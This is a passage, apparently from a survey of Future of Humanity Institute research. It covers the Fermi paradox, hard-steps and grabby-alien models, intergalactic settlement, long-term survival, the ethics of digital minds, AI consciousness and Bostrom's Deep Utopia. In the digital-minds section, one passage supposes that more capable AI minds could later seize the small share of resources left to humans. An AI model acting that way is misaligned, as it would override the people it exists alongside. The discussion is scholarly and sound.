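Hanson illustrated the idea with someone who has one hour to pick five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the third takes 0.20 hours on average and the last two take 0.24 hours each, leaving about 0.24 hours at the end. The fifth lock takes no longer than the fourth despite being ten times as hard, so the timing of a successful attempt doesn't show how lucky it was.

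Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned this into a Bayesian calculation. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Before looking at the fossil dates, they allowed the average wait for each to be anything from about five minutes, a very fast doubling time for bacteria, to 10^19 years. They then calculated how likely a planet like Earth is to complete all four before it becomes uninhabitable:

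| Chance of completing all four transitions | Probability before using the dates | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

They took the number of stars in the observable universe to be roughly 10^24. On these assumptions, we are probably alone in it.

The fossil dates can rule out very fast transitions, but they fit a long average wait and a much longer one equally well. How rare intelligence appears therefore depends on the longest average wait that the researcher allows at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this limit would have to be as low as about 16 billion years for each transition, only slightly longer than the age of the universe, to give even a 10% probability that more than one in ten Earth-like planets produce intelligence. They thought that limit far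 too strict given how little anyone knows about these transitions, so the argument that intelligence is rare is stronger than the argument for any particular estimate of how rare it is.

### The case against hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, questioned whether there were any hard steps at all. Researchers usually identify a hard step partly by the fact that it happened only once. Mills and colleagues gave three other reasons why an innovation might look unique:

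- **Lost lineages.** Other groups may have made the same innovation and died out. Plants and algae inherited their photosynthetic structures from an ancient merger with bacteria, which biologists long considered unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately about 100 million years ago, and only three such species are known. Had they lived and vanished a billion years ago, we would probably never have known.
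- **Incumbency.** The first group to succeed may occupy all the available space and leave no room for a second.
- **Pulling up the ladder.** An innovation may destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis later filled the air with it.

One possible explanation for why humans came so late is that each step in evolution may have happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals probably could not have appeared during the first half of that history either.

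Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested one version of this idea, in which vertebrates could not appear on land until there was enough oxygen, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates were on land. This made faster rates more plausible, but they still found a probability of more than 60% that the chance of intelligence evolving was below 1 in 10^12. The objection from Mills and colleagues is broader because it applies to every step, but it also requires the environmental changes themselves to have been likely. They acknowledged that if the rise of oxygen was a fluke, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

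Their explanation also doesn't entirely remove Carter's coincidence. It would still be strange for a planet's chemistry to take almost as long to become suitable as its star takes to make the planet unsuitable, unless the two processes are connected. Mills and colleagues did not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the model, partly because it leads naturally to the simplest explanation of the Fermi paradox, that intelligence arises on very few planets.

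### Grabby aliens

Hard steps also make it puzzling that humanity appeared so early, which *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain. If life must pass n hard steps, the chance of completing them grows with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long, so most civilizations should appear in the very distant future. With six steps, humanity would be among the earliest 11% of civilizations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, and among the earliest 1% if some stayed habitable for more than a trillion.

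Hanson and colleagues suggested that civilizations like ours can arise only before "grabby" civilizations fill the universe. Grabby civilizations spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent newcomers from arising there. Any civilization that sees an empty-looking sky must therefore be early.

The model needs three inputs:

1. **The number of hard steps.** Estimates from Earth's history lie roughly between 3 and 9. The model needs the equivalent figure for a region the size of a galaxy, which tends to be larger than the figure for one planet. Hanson and colleagues considered 3 to 12 plausible and used 6 as their middle estimate.
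2. **How often grabby civilizations appear.** They assumed that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which such civilizations begin. This doesn't require our descendants to become grabby. Someone on a strange planet can judge its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.
3. **The speed of expansion.** Slow civilizations would appear as enormous patches in the sky long before they arrived. We see none, so they probably travel at more than half the speed of light. In that case, in most of the places where we could have seen them, they would already have reached us and we would not exist.

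The model predicts that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Even so, the universe would look empty from Earth today, just as it would if we were alone.

Hanson and colleagues' work also leads to a new version of the Great Filter argument. They calculated how many quiet civilizations there must be for each grabby one before we should expect others in our galaxy. At their middle estimate, the ratio must exceed 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilization in the galaxy's whole history. It must exceed ten million for us to expect one that is active now, assuming that quiet civilizations last a million years. If only one civilization in ten million ever expands, humanity's chances of doing so look poor. Optimism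 about humanity's future in space is therefore a reason to doubt that we will find other civilizations nearby.

Every doubt about hard steps also applies to this model, which assumes in addition that expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an expanding civilization might leave only faint traces, which would make an empty-looking sky much weaker evidence that nobody is spreading. Hanson and colleagues had considered this possibility. In that case, the silence could not be used to infer the speed of expansion, but astronomers might find long circular arcs in the sky at the borders of alien regions.

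### What could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how much probability to give to extremely low rates for the origin of life and the later steps. Laboratory work could narrow the range by finding an easy route from chemistry to cells. Until then, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the absence of visible civilizations, depending on whether they expect such a route or think life began by a freak accident.

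A second, philosophical disagreement is about whether our own existence is evidence of how common intelligence is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed it is not, since any observer will find that intelligence arose where they live. Under the self-indication assumption, we should instead favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they predict. If one theory predicts ten civilizations and another predicts ten billion, the second becomes a billion times more likely relative to the first. With this assumption, their model implies that intelligent life arises easily, so something else must explain why we see no other civilizations. The explanation could well be a filter ahead of us.

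Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were reluctant to accept the assumption because it practically guarantees a huge or infinite universe before anyone looks through a telescope. They left the matter unresolved, and no observation of other planets would resolve it. Observations could still test other parts of the argument:

| Possible discovery | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Life on Mars with a separate origin | Life starts easily, so the Filter comes later and may be ahead of us |
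| Life on Mars related to life on Earth | Little about how easily life starts, since it may have travelled between the planets |
| Signs of life on many Earth-like planets, but almost no oxygen | Life starts easily, but photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is a hard step |
| Oxygen-rich air on many older Earth-like planets | Mills and colleagues are right about at least the early steps |
| Planets of small, long-lived stars that suit complex life | Humanity really is early, which favours the grabby model |
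| Another civilization in our galaxy that has not expanded | Very few civilizations expand, which is bad news for humanity |

Red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years, could help test two of the theories against each other. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predicted that something makes these stars at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than the Sun. Otherwise we would expect to find ourselves orbiting one. Hanson and colleagues don't need that prediction, because their deadline would arrive before most life around red dwarfs had time to evolve. Better climate models of red dwarf planets could therefore provide evidence even if we don't detect alien life.

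## How far could a civilization spread, and how long could it last?

The grabby model and Bostrom's figures for the cosmic endowment both assume that a civilization can cross the space between galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to show that it can. They designed a project to settle every galaxy within range and calculated that the launch would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in a few hours. Their immediate interest was the Fermi paradox, because if humans could do this, so could aliens in millions of other galaxies.

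Sandberg later pursued a research programme called Grand Futures, on the wider question of what physics allows a civilization to achieve. His book of the same name was unpublished when FHI closed, and it is unclear whether it has come out since.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg used exploratory engineering and assumed that future technology will let people copy anything nature does and automate any task. Nature already has self-copying machines, such as the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns. They settled on a 30-gram replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit was a 500-tonne design from 1980, which assumed far less new technology.

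The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun, made by dismantling Mercury. Work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the power would go to launching material into space. Factories would take five years to turn half of that material into new collectors, which would beam energy back to speed up the mining. On these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors would become more than 600 in the first five years. The whole planet would be gone after 31 years, with most of the mining done in the last four.

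Magnetic launchers or lasers would fire the probes, so a probe would need fuel only to slow down on arrival. To slow a replicator of mass m₁ by a speed Δv, the probe must start with a mass m₀ that satisfies

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

where c is the speed of light and u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust. Because of the logarithm, the starting mass climbs extremely fast as the speed rises. A fission rocket that stops 30 grams from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tonnes, but from 80% of the speed of light it weighs 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched each kind of rocket to a speed it could handle:

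| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Greatest distance reached (as measured today) | Galaxies reached | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

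The last column assumes that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into power and that the launchers waste half of that power. With 500-tonne replicators, the same launches would need about 900 to 11,400 years of solar output, which is still short compared with the journeys. Each probe would fly straight to its own galaxy, build a swarm there and send copies to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations of probes could reach almost every star.

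### Engineering and motive

The design breaks no known law of physics, but the engineering is much less certain. Armstrong and Sandberg thought its weakest points were rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies.

They assumed that a fission rocket could use 90% of the energy available from its fuel. At 50%, the project could still work, but by the rocket equation the probe would be about a hundred times heavier, and the launch would take two days of solar output instead of half an hour.

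Dust is a more serious problem. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that about one probe in 31 would survive the longest journey, so they assumed 40 would be sent to each galaxy. But the number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust. If there were ten times as much dust, the same formula would require hundreds of trillions of probes for each of the most distant galaxies, though slower probes or better shields would reduce that number.

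The replicator must also still work after billions of years in space. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that if engineers can make a probe's contents inert for a trip between stars, they can probably do so for a trip between galaxies. This is a large extrapolation, since the trip between galaxies could take many thousands of times as long and nobody has tested a machine over either period.

We also can't learn from physics whether anyone would want to do this. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that it wouldn't take a consensus. Once energy is plentiful, a single religious movement, a group of space enthusiasts or a persecuted minority could launch probes on its own. A government that wanted to stop such groups might have to send "police probes" everywhere first, and one civilization might expand only to keep another from doing so. These arguments make it hard to believe that every civilization able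 to leave would stay at home, but they are much less useful for estimating how often one would leave.

### The affectable universe

The distances in the table are limited because the universe is expanding. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021), which the Future of Humanity Institute filed under macrostrategy, sets out these limits. The observable universe, the region from which light or some other signal has had time to reach us since the Big Bang, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. The "affectable universe", Ord's name for the region we could still influence if we started now and moved at the speed of light, has a radius of only 16.5 billion light years. Both figures use today's distances between galaxies.

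The two regions differ because the universe's expansion is speeding up. In the long run, the distance between separate groups of galaxies will double about every 12 billion years. Light that leaves Earth now will never reach a galaxy that is far enough away, because the gap between them will keep growing. Between the Big Bang and the infinite future, light can cover at most 62.9 billion light years on this scale. It has already covered 46.4 billion, which leaves 16.5 billion.

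The affectable universe is about 4.5% of the observable universe by volume. Ord estimated that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, several times as many as Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach. His figure is higher because he counted every galaxy that light could reach and used a higher estimate of galaxy density.

A ship that held a constant half of light speed could get half as far as light, or about 8 billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes would get only half that far because they coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes.

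About three galaxies slip out of reach every year. That sounds alarming, but it is only one part in 5 billion:

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group |

Ord concluded that there was no reason to rush, because waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one in 5 billion. This supports Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed. After about 150 billion years, no signal will cross from one group of galaxies to the next. Ord called the time before then the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

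These limits are much better supported than the probe design, because they follow from measurements of the universe and don't depend on what anyone builds. However, they assume that the density of dark energy, which accelerates the universe's expansion, stays constant. If expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a traveller could reach. If dark energy grew denser, expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Ord wrote that the measurements fitted a constant density but could not yet rule out the alternatives.

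A civilization may also be unable to use most of the matter it can reach, because about 98% of the matter in the affectable universe is dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies. But stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilization that learned to use black holes this way could therefore get far more energy from a star than by collecting its light.

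### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Some animals aestivate, or sleep through the hot season. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested that advanced civilizations might do the same. The paper is in a 2016 volume of the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*.

Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A well-designed computer can avoid most erasures, but it still has to erase errors. The radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to roughly 10^−30 degrees, and other radiation, caused by the expansion of the universe, will stop the temperature from falling further. The same energy would then be enough for about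 10^30 times as many erasures.

A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore expand early, leave machines to guard its territory and go dormant. Sandberg and colleagues also gave a more cautious estimate, because cooling stops reducing errors at about 10^−8 kelvin. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, and erasing a bit would then take roughly 300 million times less energy than it does now.

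This explains the empty sky only if the sleepers are nearly invisible, but they would have reason to protect their resources in ways we could see. For example, they might steer galaxies apart, because collisions throw matter into intergalactic space. That would be visible from very far away, and nobody has seen anything like it. Sandberg and colleagues inferred that any sleepers near us either care little about resources outside their own region or don't mind losing contact between regions. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post announcing the paper, mentions a similar difficulty: even a sleeping civilization should have machines that gather gas and keep stars from drifting away.

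The most damaging objection concerns the physics. To erase a bit, a computer has to move the bit's disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, pointed out that in the original argument, all this entropy goes into the cold background radiation. But anything that has not yet reached its maximum entropy can absorb some, at one bit for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of the sky.

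Suppose a civilization has a hot object and a cold one. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power bit erasures and put the entropy into the cold object. The engine can run until both objects reach the same temperature, and it erases the same number of bits whether it runs today or a trillion years from now. The universe is still full of such temperature differences. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson wrote that a civilization can use them at any time "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

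Waiting does help once everything a civilization owns has reached a single temperature, because the only difference left to use is between its possessions and the background sky. In Bennett and colleagues' model, an object ten times as hot as the background can power about 150 times as many erasures if the background first becomes a hundred times colder. But a civilization reaches that stage only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the differences within it. Until then, it has reason to expand and use those differences without waiting.

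Sandberg confirmed to the critics that they had summarized the argument fairly. He and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. Ord still described the gain from waiting in his 2021 paper, but treated it as an upper bound and noted the criticism. Bennett and colleagues cautioned that their own model leaves out features of the real background radiation, such as its falling density. A more realistic model might undermine both sides' arguments.

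### Surviving through backup copies

Anything that faces the same risk of destruction every century will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) asked whether copying could prevent this. Suppose there are N copies, each with an independent probability µ of being lost in a given period, and survivors quickly replace any that are lost. The chance of losing all N in the same period is then µ^N.

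A fixed number of copies only delays the end, but if the number keeps growing, the risk in each period can shrink fast enough to leave a chance of lasting forever. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that it is enough for the number of copies to grow with the logarithm of time, as long as the base of the logarithm is less than 1/µ, where µ is the probability that a given copy is destroyed in one period.

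For example, suppose µ is 10% per century, and the owner starts with one copy and uses a base of 5. Nine copies are enough after a million centuries, and 13 after a billion. The chance of surviving forever is about 40%, and nearly all of the danger comes in the early centuries, when there are few copies.

The proof is sound, but it is hard to make the copies independent. Copies around the same star could all be destroyed with it, and a fault in the system that replaces lost copies could affect every one of them. Sandberg and Armstrong suggested several replacement systems, with further systems to repair those. They accepted that shared dangers would still become the main risk after a certain point, and that adding copies would then not help.

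Settling other galaxies would make the copies more independent. Ord noted that in the era of isolation, a disaster in one group of galaxies could no longer spread to another. But no group could replace copies lost in another, so each would have to rely on its own. Ord also warned that even if a civilization survived, its values could drift until its original aims were lost.

The backup scheme could let a civilization survive for an extremely long time, but not forever. The number of copies can't keep growing if the supply of reachable matter is finite, and matter may also be unstable over very long periods. Krauss and Starkman (2000) had already concluded in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no civilization can survive forever in a universe with constant dark energy.

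### Do societies grow old?

In the simplest version of the backup calculation, an old copy has the same risk of failing as a new one. An adult's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles about every six or seven years. If societies aged the same way, a long future would be much harder to achieve.

Sandberg also studied how long civilizations last, and showed in 2023 that they do not age, according to Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*. Harper found a matching pattern in a separate analysis of agrarian civilizations, whose risk of ending stayed roughly constant as they got older. An earlier study by Arbesman reached the same conclusion about 42 ancient empires. According to the summary of that study in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

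In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer and colleagues analysed 324 premodern states from five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off.

Part of the disagreement may be about what to count, since a civilization can outlast many of the states within it. Arbesman's sample was also small and stopped at 600 CE, so he could easily have missed a rise in risk during a society's early years. Neither result suggests that societies have a maximum age. But even at a constant risk of 0.5% a year, half of all societies would be gone within 140 years.

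These findings are harder to apply to humanity as a whole. When a premodern state fell, its people usually lived on under another ruler, and neighbouring societies could resettle the land. A species confined to one planet has no neighbours who could resettle it. If the species spread across many galaxies, each settlement would have more neighbours than any empire in these studies.

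## What would a good future with superintelligence look like?

A civilization could settle billions of galaxies and last trillions of years without anyone in it having a life worth living. In FHI's last years, Bostrom and several colleagues wrote about what would make a future on that scale good. Some of these texts are finished arguments, while others are drafts or bullet-point lists.

### Minds that gain more than we do

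The desiderata paper discussed how to keep people from mistreating digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) asked what would happen if people treated such minds fairly. The paper came out in 2021 as a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on moral status.

It starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers might one day build something like it. They preferred the term "super-beneficiary", for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A "super-patient" is a being whose moral status is higher than a human's, so the same interest counts for more. They concentrated on super-beneficiaries, because some philosophers deny that any being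 could have a higher status than a human. They found nine routes:

| Route | How it could work | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Copying is fast, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans | Views that add up the claims of individuals |
| Cost of living | Hardware may cost less than food, housing and transport | Almost any view that gives digital minds moral status |
| Speed | A mind that runs a thousand times faster lives a thousand years in one | Views that count time as the mind experiences it |
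| More pleasure | Designers could leave out boredom and most pain | Views on which pleasure matters |
| Stronger pleasure | Designers could create joys no human brain can feel | Views on which pleasure matters |
| Easy preferences | A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist | Views on which getting what one wants matters |
| Strong preferences | A mind might want things more intensely than any human does | The same views, if strength can be compared between minds |
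| Other goods | A mind might sustain more friendships, achieve more and never do wrong | Views that list several kinds of good |
| Size | The most efficient mind may be far smaller or larger than ours | Most views |

The argument that pleasure could be made stronger comes from evolution. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, but a designer could make pleasure just as intense.

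Strong preferences are the most doubtful route. In standard utility theory, the strength of a preference is defined only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so comparing the preferences of two minds requires a further rule. A rule that gives every agent an equal say might count a thermostat as much as a person. One that weights agents by their bargaining power comes close to "might makes right", as Shulman and Bostrom admitted.

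They pointed out that if larger minds have less wellbeing per unit of resources, a fixed amount of resources produces the most wellbeing in vast numbers of tiny minds. If larger minds have more, a few giant minds are better. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were best.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route produces only a crowd of ordinary minds. A trillion such minds may together outweigh humanity even if none of them gains more from a dollar than a human would. Someone who thinks many small claims can't add up to override one person's large claim can reject the crowd's claims on that basis, but not the claim of a single mind that gains a thousand times as much as a human from the same dollar. If a government divides a fixed budget equally, the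 crowd is the bigger problem because it would take nearly everything, while a single super-beneficiary would get only one share.

### Who gets the resources?

A simple utilitarian would have to give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Most people reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom argued that widely accepted principles also cause problems.

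Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government pays each of ten billion people a basic income of $1,000 a year. If ten trillion digital minds have an equal right to it, the same budget gives each human and digital mind about a dollar. That might be enough to run a digital mind, but a human would starve. Giving the money to whoever benefits most from it would be no better for humans, since a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Digital minds could also outvote humans, as in the voting trilemma.

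We might avoid the problem by never creating such minds. On a person-affecting view, nobody has a duty to create them, and there is a duty not to if they would harm people who already exist. But Shulman and Bostrom noted that a strict version of this view also implies that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change, which most people find unacceptable. Nor does the view solve the problem once the minds exist.

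Humans could claim privileges over digital minds, much as states now spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom urged caution about this argument because people once used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression. A principle of favouring members of one's own community also might not exclude digital minds. For example, an AI that has worked beside someone for years may be closer to that person than a stranger on the other side of the world.

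They favoured a compromise, which they illustrated with three policies:

- **A:** humans get all the resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For ordinary humans, C may be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds could make the world much richer. If the economy grew a million times larger, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred times today's world output. The reasoning is the same as for epsilon-magnanimity, except that here humans receive the tiny share.

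Making the bargain last is much harder. Faster and more capable minds would hugely outnumber humans and could later decide to take the 0.01% left to them. Shulman and Bostrom suggested creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the bargain and will design their successors to want the same.

That raises the question of whether it is right to engineer somebody's consent. Many people would object to parents who altered their children's genes to make them loyal. Shulman and Bostrom saw two ways in which designing an AI differs. A programmer has to give an AI some preferences, so there may be no natural default to preserve. The programmer might also be able to add respect for humans without creating the inner conflict that a child might suffer. These points weaken the objection, but Shulman and Bostrom left the question open, and the compromise may depend on the answer.

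Shulman and Bostrom defended limits on reproduction and voting for digital minds, much like those in the desiderata paper, by asking what we would accept for humans in the same position. If people could have a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births, so similar limits on digital minds need not be discrimination.

### An abandoned book

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) covered far more topics in much less depth in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They first drafted the paper in 2020 and released it in 2022. It is a long list of bullet points that they were not ready to endorse "officially". One of them apparently described it as "the wreckage of an abandoned book project" in the discussion of a critical post, *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*.

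Some entries discuss engineered consent. An AI capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without it, but consent is not enough, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass. Designers also shouldn't create minds that would probably lead wretched lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

Protecting digital minds would require inspecting privately owned computers, since an owner could imprison or torture a mind there unseen. Bostrom and Shulman suggested a digital inspector that reports any crime and then deletes its memory of everything else. This might protect privacy better than the freedom tags in Bostrom's surveillance thought experiment, as long as the public can check the inspector's code and nobody can secretly change it.

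They also offered several minimum shares for humanity, with decreasing confidence. One would give every person at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe. Ord counts about 20 billion reachable galaxies, so each person would get at least a fifty-thousandth of a galaxy, or about two million stars if the galaxy has 100 billion. Another would leave existing humanity in control of perhaps 10% of everything. That is a thousand times the share in policy C, which is also on the list, and a total utilitarian would lose a tenth of the possible value instead of a ten-thousandth. The two had evidently not settled how large a "small" share for humans should be.

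Their advice for the present was more practical. They thought it unclear whether any existing AI was conscious, but pointed out that ordinary training methods would be extremely unethical if anyone used them on humans. They recommended three inexpensive measures:

- Developers should store enough data to restore their most advanced AIs later, perhaps at 0.1% of the cost of running them.
- The largest AI organizations should make somebody responsible for the interests of digital minds.
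- Somebody should run a pilot project that changes a real system for the sake of its welfare, for instance by arranging for its rewards to be better than it expects.

They thought it was too early to call for government regulation and didn't want the most conscientious developers to burden themselves so heavily that they fell behind.

The critical post, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, found the list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if Bostrom and Shulman were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic concepts no longer apply. This criticism has some merit, because consent and voting both assume separate individuals with fairly stable wishes, and digital minds might merge, copy themselves or edit their own wishes. But the alternative is to invent new concepts for beings nobody has met, and familiar concepts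 at least give lawmakers a starting point.

### How could anyone tell whether an AI is conscious?

Much of this depends on which AIs have experiences, and neither text offers a test. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was a more systematic attempt at one. Patrick Butlin of FHI and Robert Long, who had led the institute's work on digital minds, wrote the report with 17 others, including neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers.

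Butlin, Long and colleagues adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. On this view, a system is conscious if and only if it performs the right kind of computation, whatever it is made of. They derived 14 "indicator properties" from what several leading scientific theories of consciousness would require of a machine. A system with more of these properties is a stronger candidate for consciousness, but they set no threshold for counting a system as conscious.

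Global workspace theory, for example, holds that the brain contains many specialized systems that share a small central workspace, and that information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, which broadcasts it to all of those systems. The corresponding indicators include specialized modules, a workspace with limited capacity, and the broadcast. Other indicators concern feedback loops in perception, a system's ability to monitor its own reliability, a model of its own attention, and the pursuit of goals.

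The researchers looked at how AI systems work inside because behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness. A language model trained on human writing can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any. In Perceiver, a DeepMind design, they found something like a limited workspace but no proper broadcast. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building a system that had the indicators.

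The method's reliability depends on its working hypothesis. If consciousness requires a living body, a machine could have all 14 properties and feel nothing. The report also left out integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on a system's physical structure and not just its computations. Even correctly judging a system conscious wouldn't show whether it can suffer, which is what its owner would most need to know. The report's verdict covers only systems that existed in 2023.

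### Life in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom turned from digital minds to what would be left for people. The book, published about three weeks before FHI closed, is an unusual mix of fictional lectures, interruptions from students, and a fable about a fox.

Bostrom assumes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. In this "solved world", technology can do almost anything physics allows, and people can reshape their own bodies and minds. *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, contrasts this with the "shallow" utopias of earlier writers, which still have scarcity and disease but handle them better.

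The first problem is **shallow redundancy**, in which machines do everybody's job. Bostrom thought a culture of leisure could deal with this. Children and retired people already live without paid work, and schools could teach people to enjoy conversation, art and nature instead of preparing them for employment.

**Deep redundancy** goes further because it also removes the practical reason for many activities outside work. Daniel S. Smith, in a *Times of Israel* blog, gives the example of Bill Gates, who doesn't need to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a solved world, his teeth would be cleaned without his noticing, and a pill would keep him fitter than exercise could. People wouldn't need to study if a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains, or to shop if an AI knew their tastes better than they did. A robot might even do much of the work of parenting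 better than parents do. People now do many of these things partly for enjoyment as well as out of need.

Bostrom's defence of utopia has five layers. The first is pleasure, which he thought people underrate because it sounds trivial. The second is the quality of experience, such as taking pleasure in beauty, knowledge or a loved one. The third is activity that people value for its own sake.

The fourth layer is artificial purpose. People could set themselves goals that, by definition, only their own effort can achieve. For example, a machine could easily put a golf ball in a hole, but that would not be golf, because the game requires the player to use a club. The last layer is relationships and traditions. If a friend wants you in particular to sing at a wedding, or a dead relative hoped you would keep up a custom, a machine can't do it for you.

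The first three layers seem safe from automation, since nobody can enjoy a sunset on another person's behalf. Purpose is less secure, because a goal that someone adopts only to have a goal may feel contrived. Technology could remove that feeling, but it wouldn't make the goal matter more. Bostrom similarly noted that people could edit their brains so that they never felt bored, but their lives might still be boring. How much that matters depends on whether interest and purpose are valuable in themselves or only for how they feel, and philosophers disagree about this.

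### What reviewers made of it

*Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, describes Bostrom's subject as having shifted since *Superintelligence* from AI's existential threat to its "existentialist" one. Several reviewers wanted firmer conclusions. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Robin Hanson quotes one who thought the book surveyed possible answers but avoided the harder task of making specific predictions. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* notes that the last lecture breaks off just before Bostrom reveals the meaning of life.

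Bostrom presented *Deep Utopia* as an exploration. According to a favourable notice in Kirkus Reviews, he called the solved world a "philosophical particle accelerator". Physicists smash particles together under extreme conditions to find out what they are made of, and Bostrom removes every practical problem to find out what people value for its own sake. This is a fair defence against the complaint about predictions, but a weaker one against the complaint that he doesn't rank the values he finds, since the experiment was supposed to help rank them.

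The more serious criticism is that the book avoids politics. Smith complained that it mostly neglects class relations. *New Book Summary*, a reader's summary, confirms that Bostrom leaves aside the coordination and governance problems that stand in the way of utopia. The reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor (*Deep Utopia*, 2024) found no answer to whether humanity is wise enough to create a utopia, and thought the book fell short emotionally.

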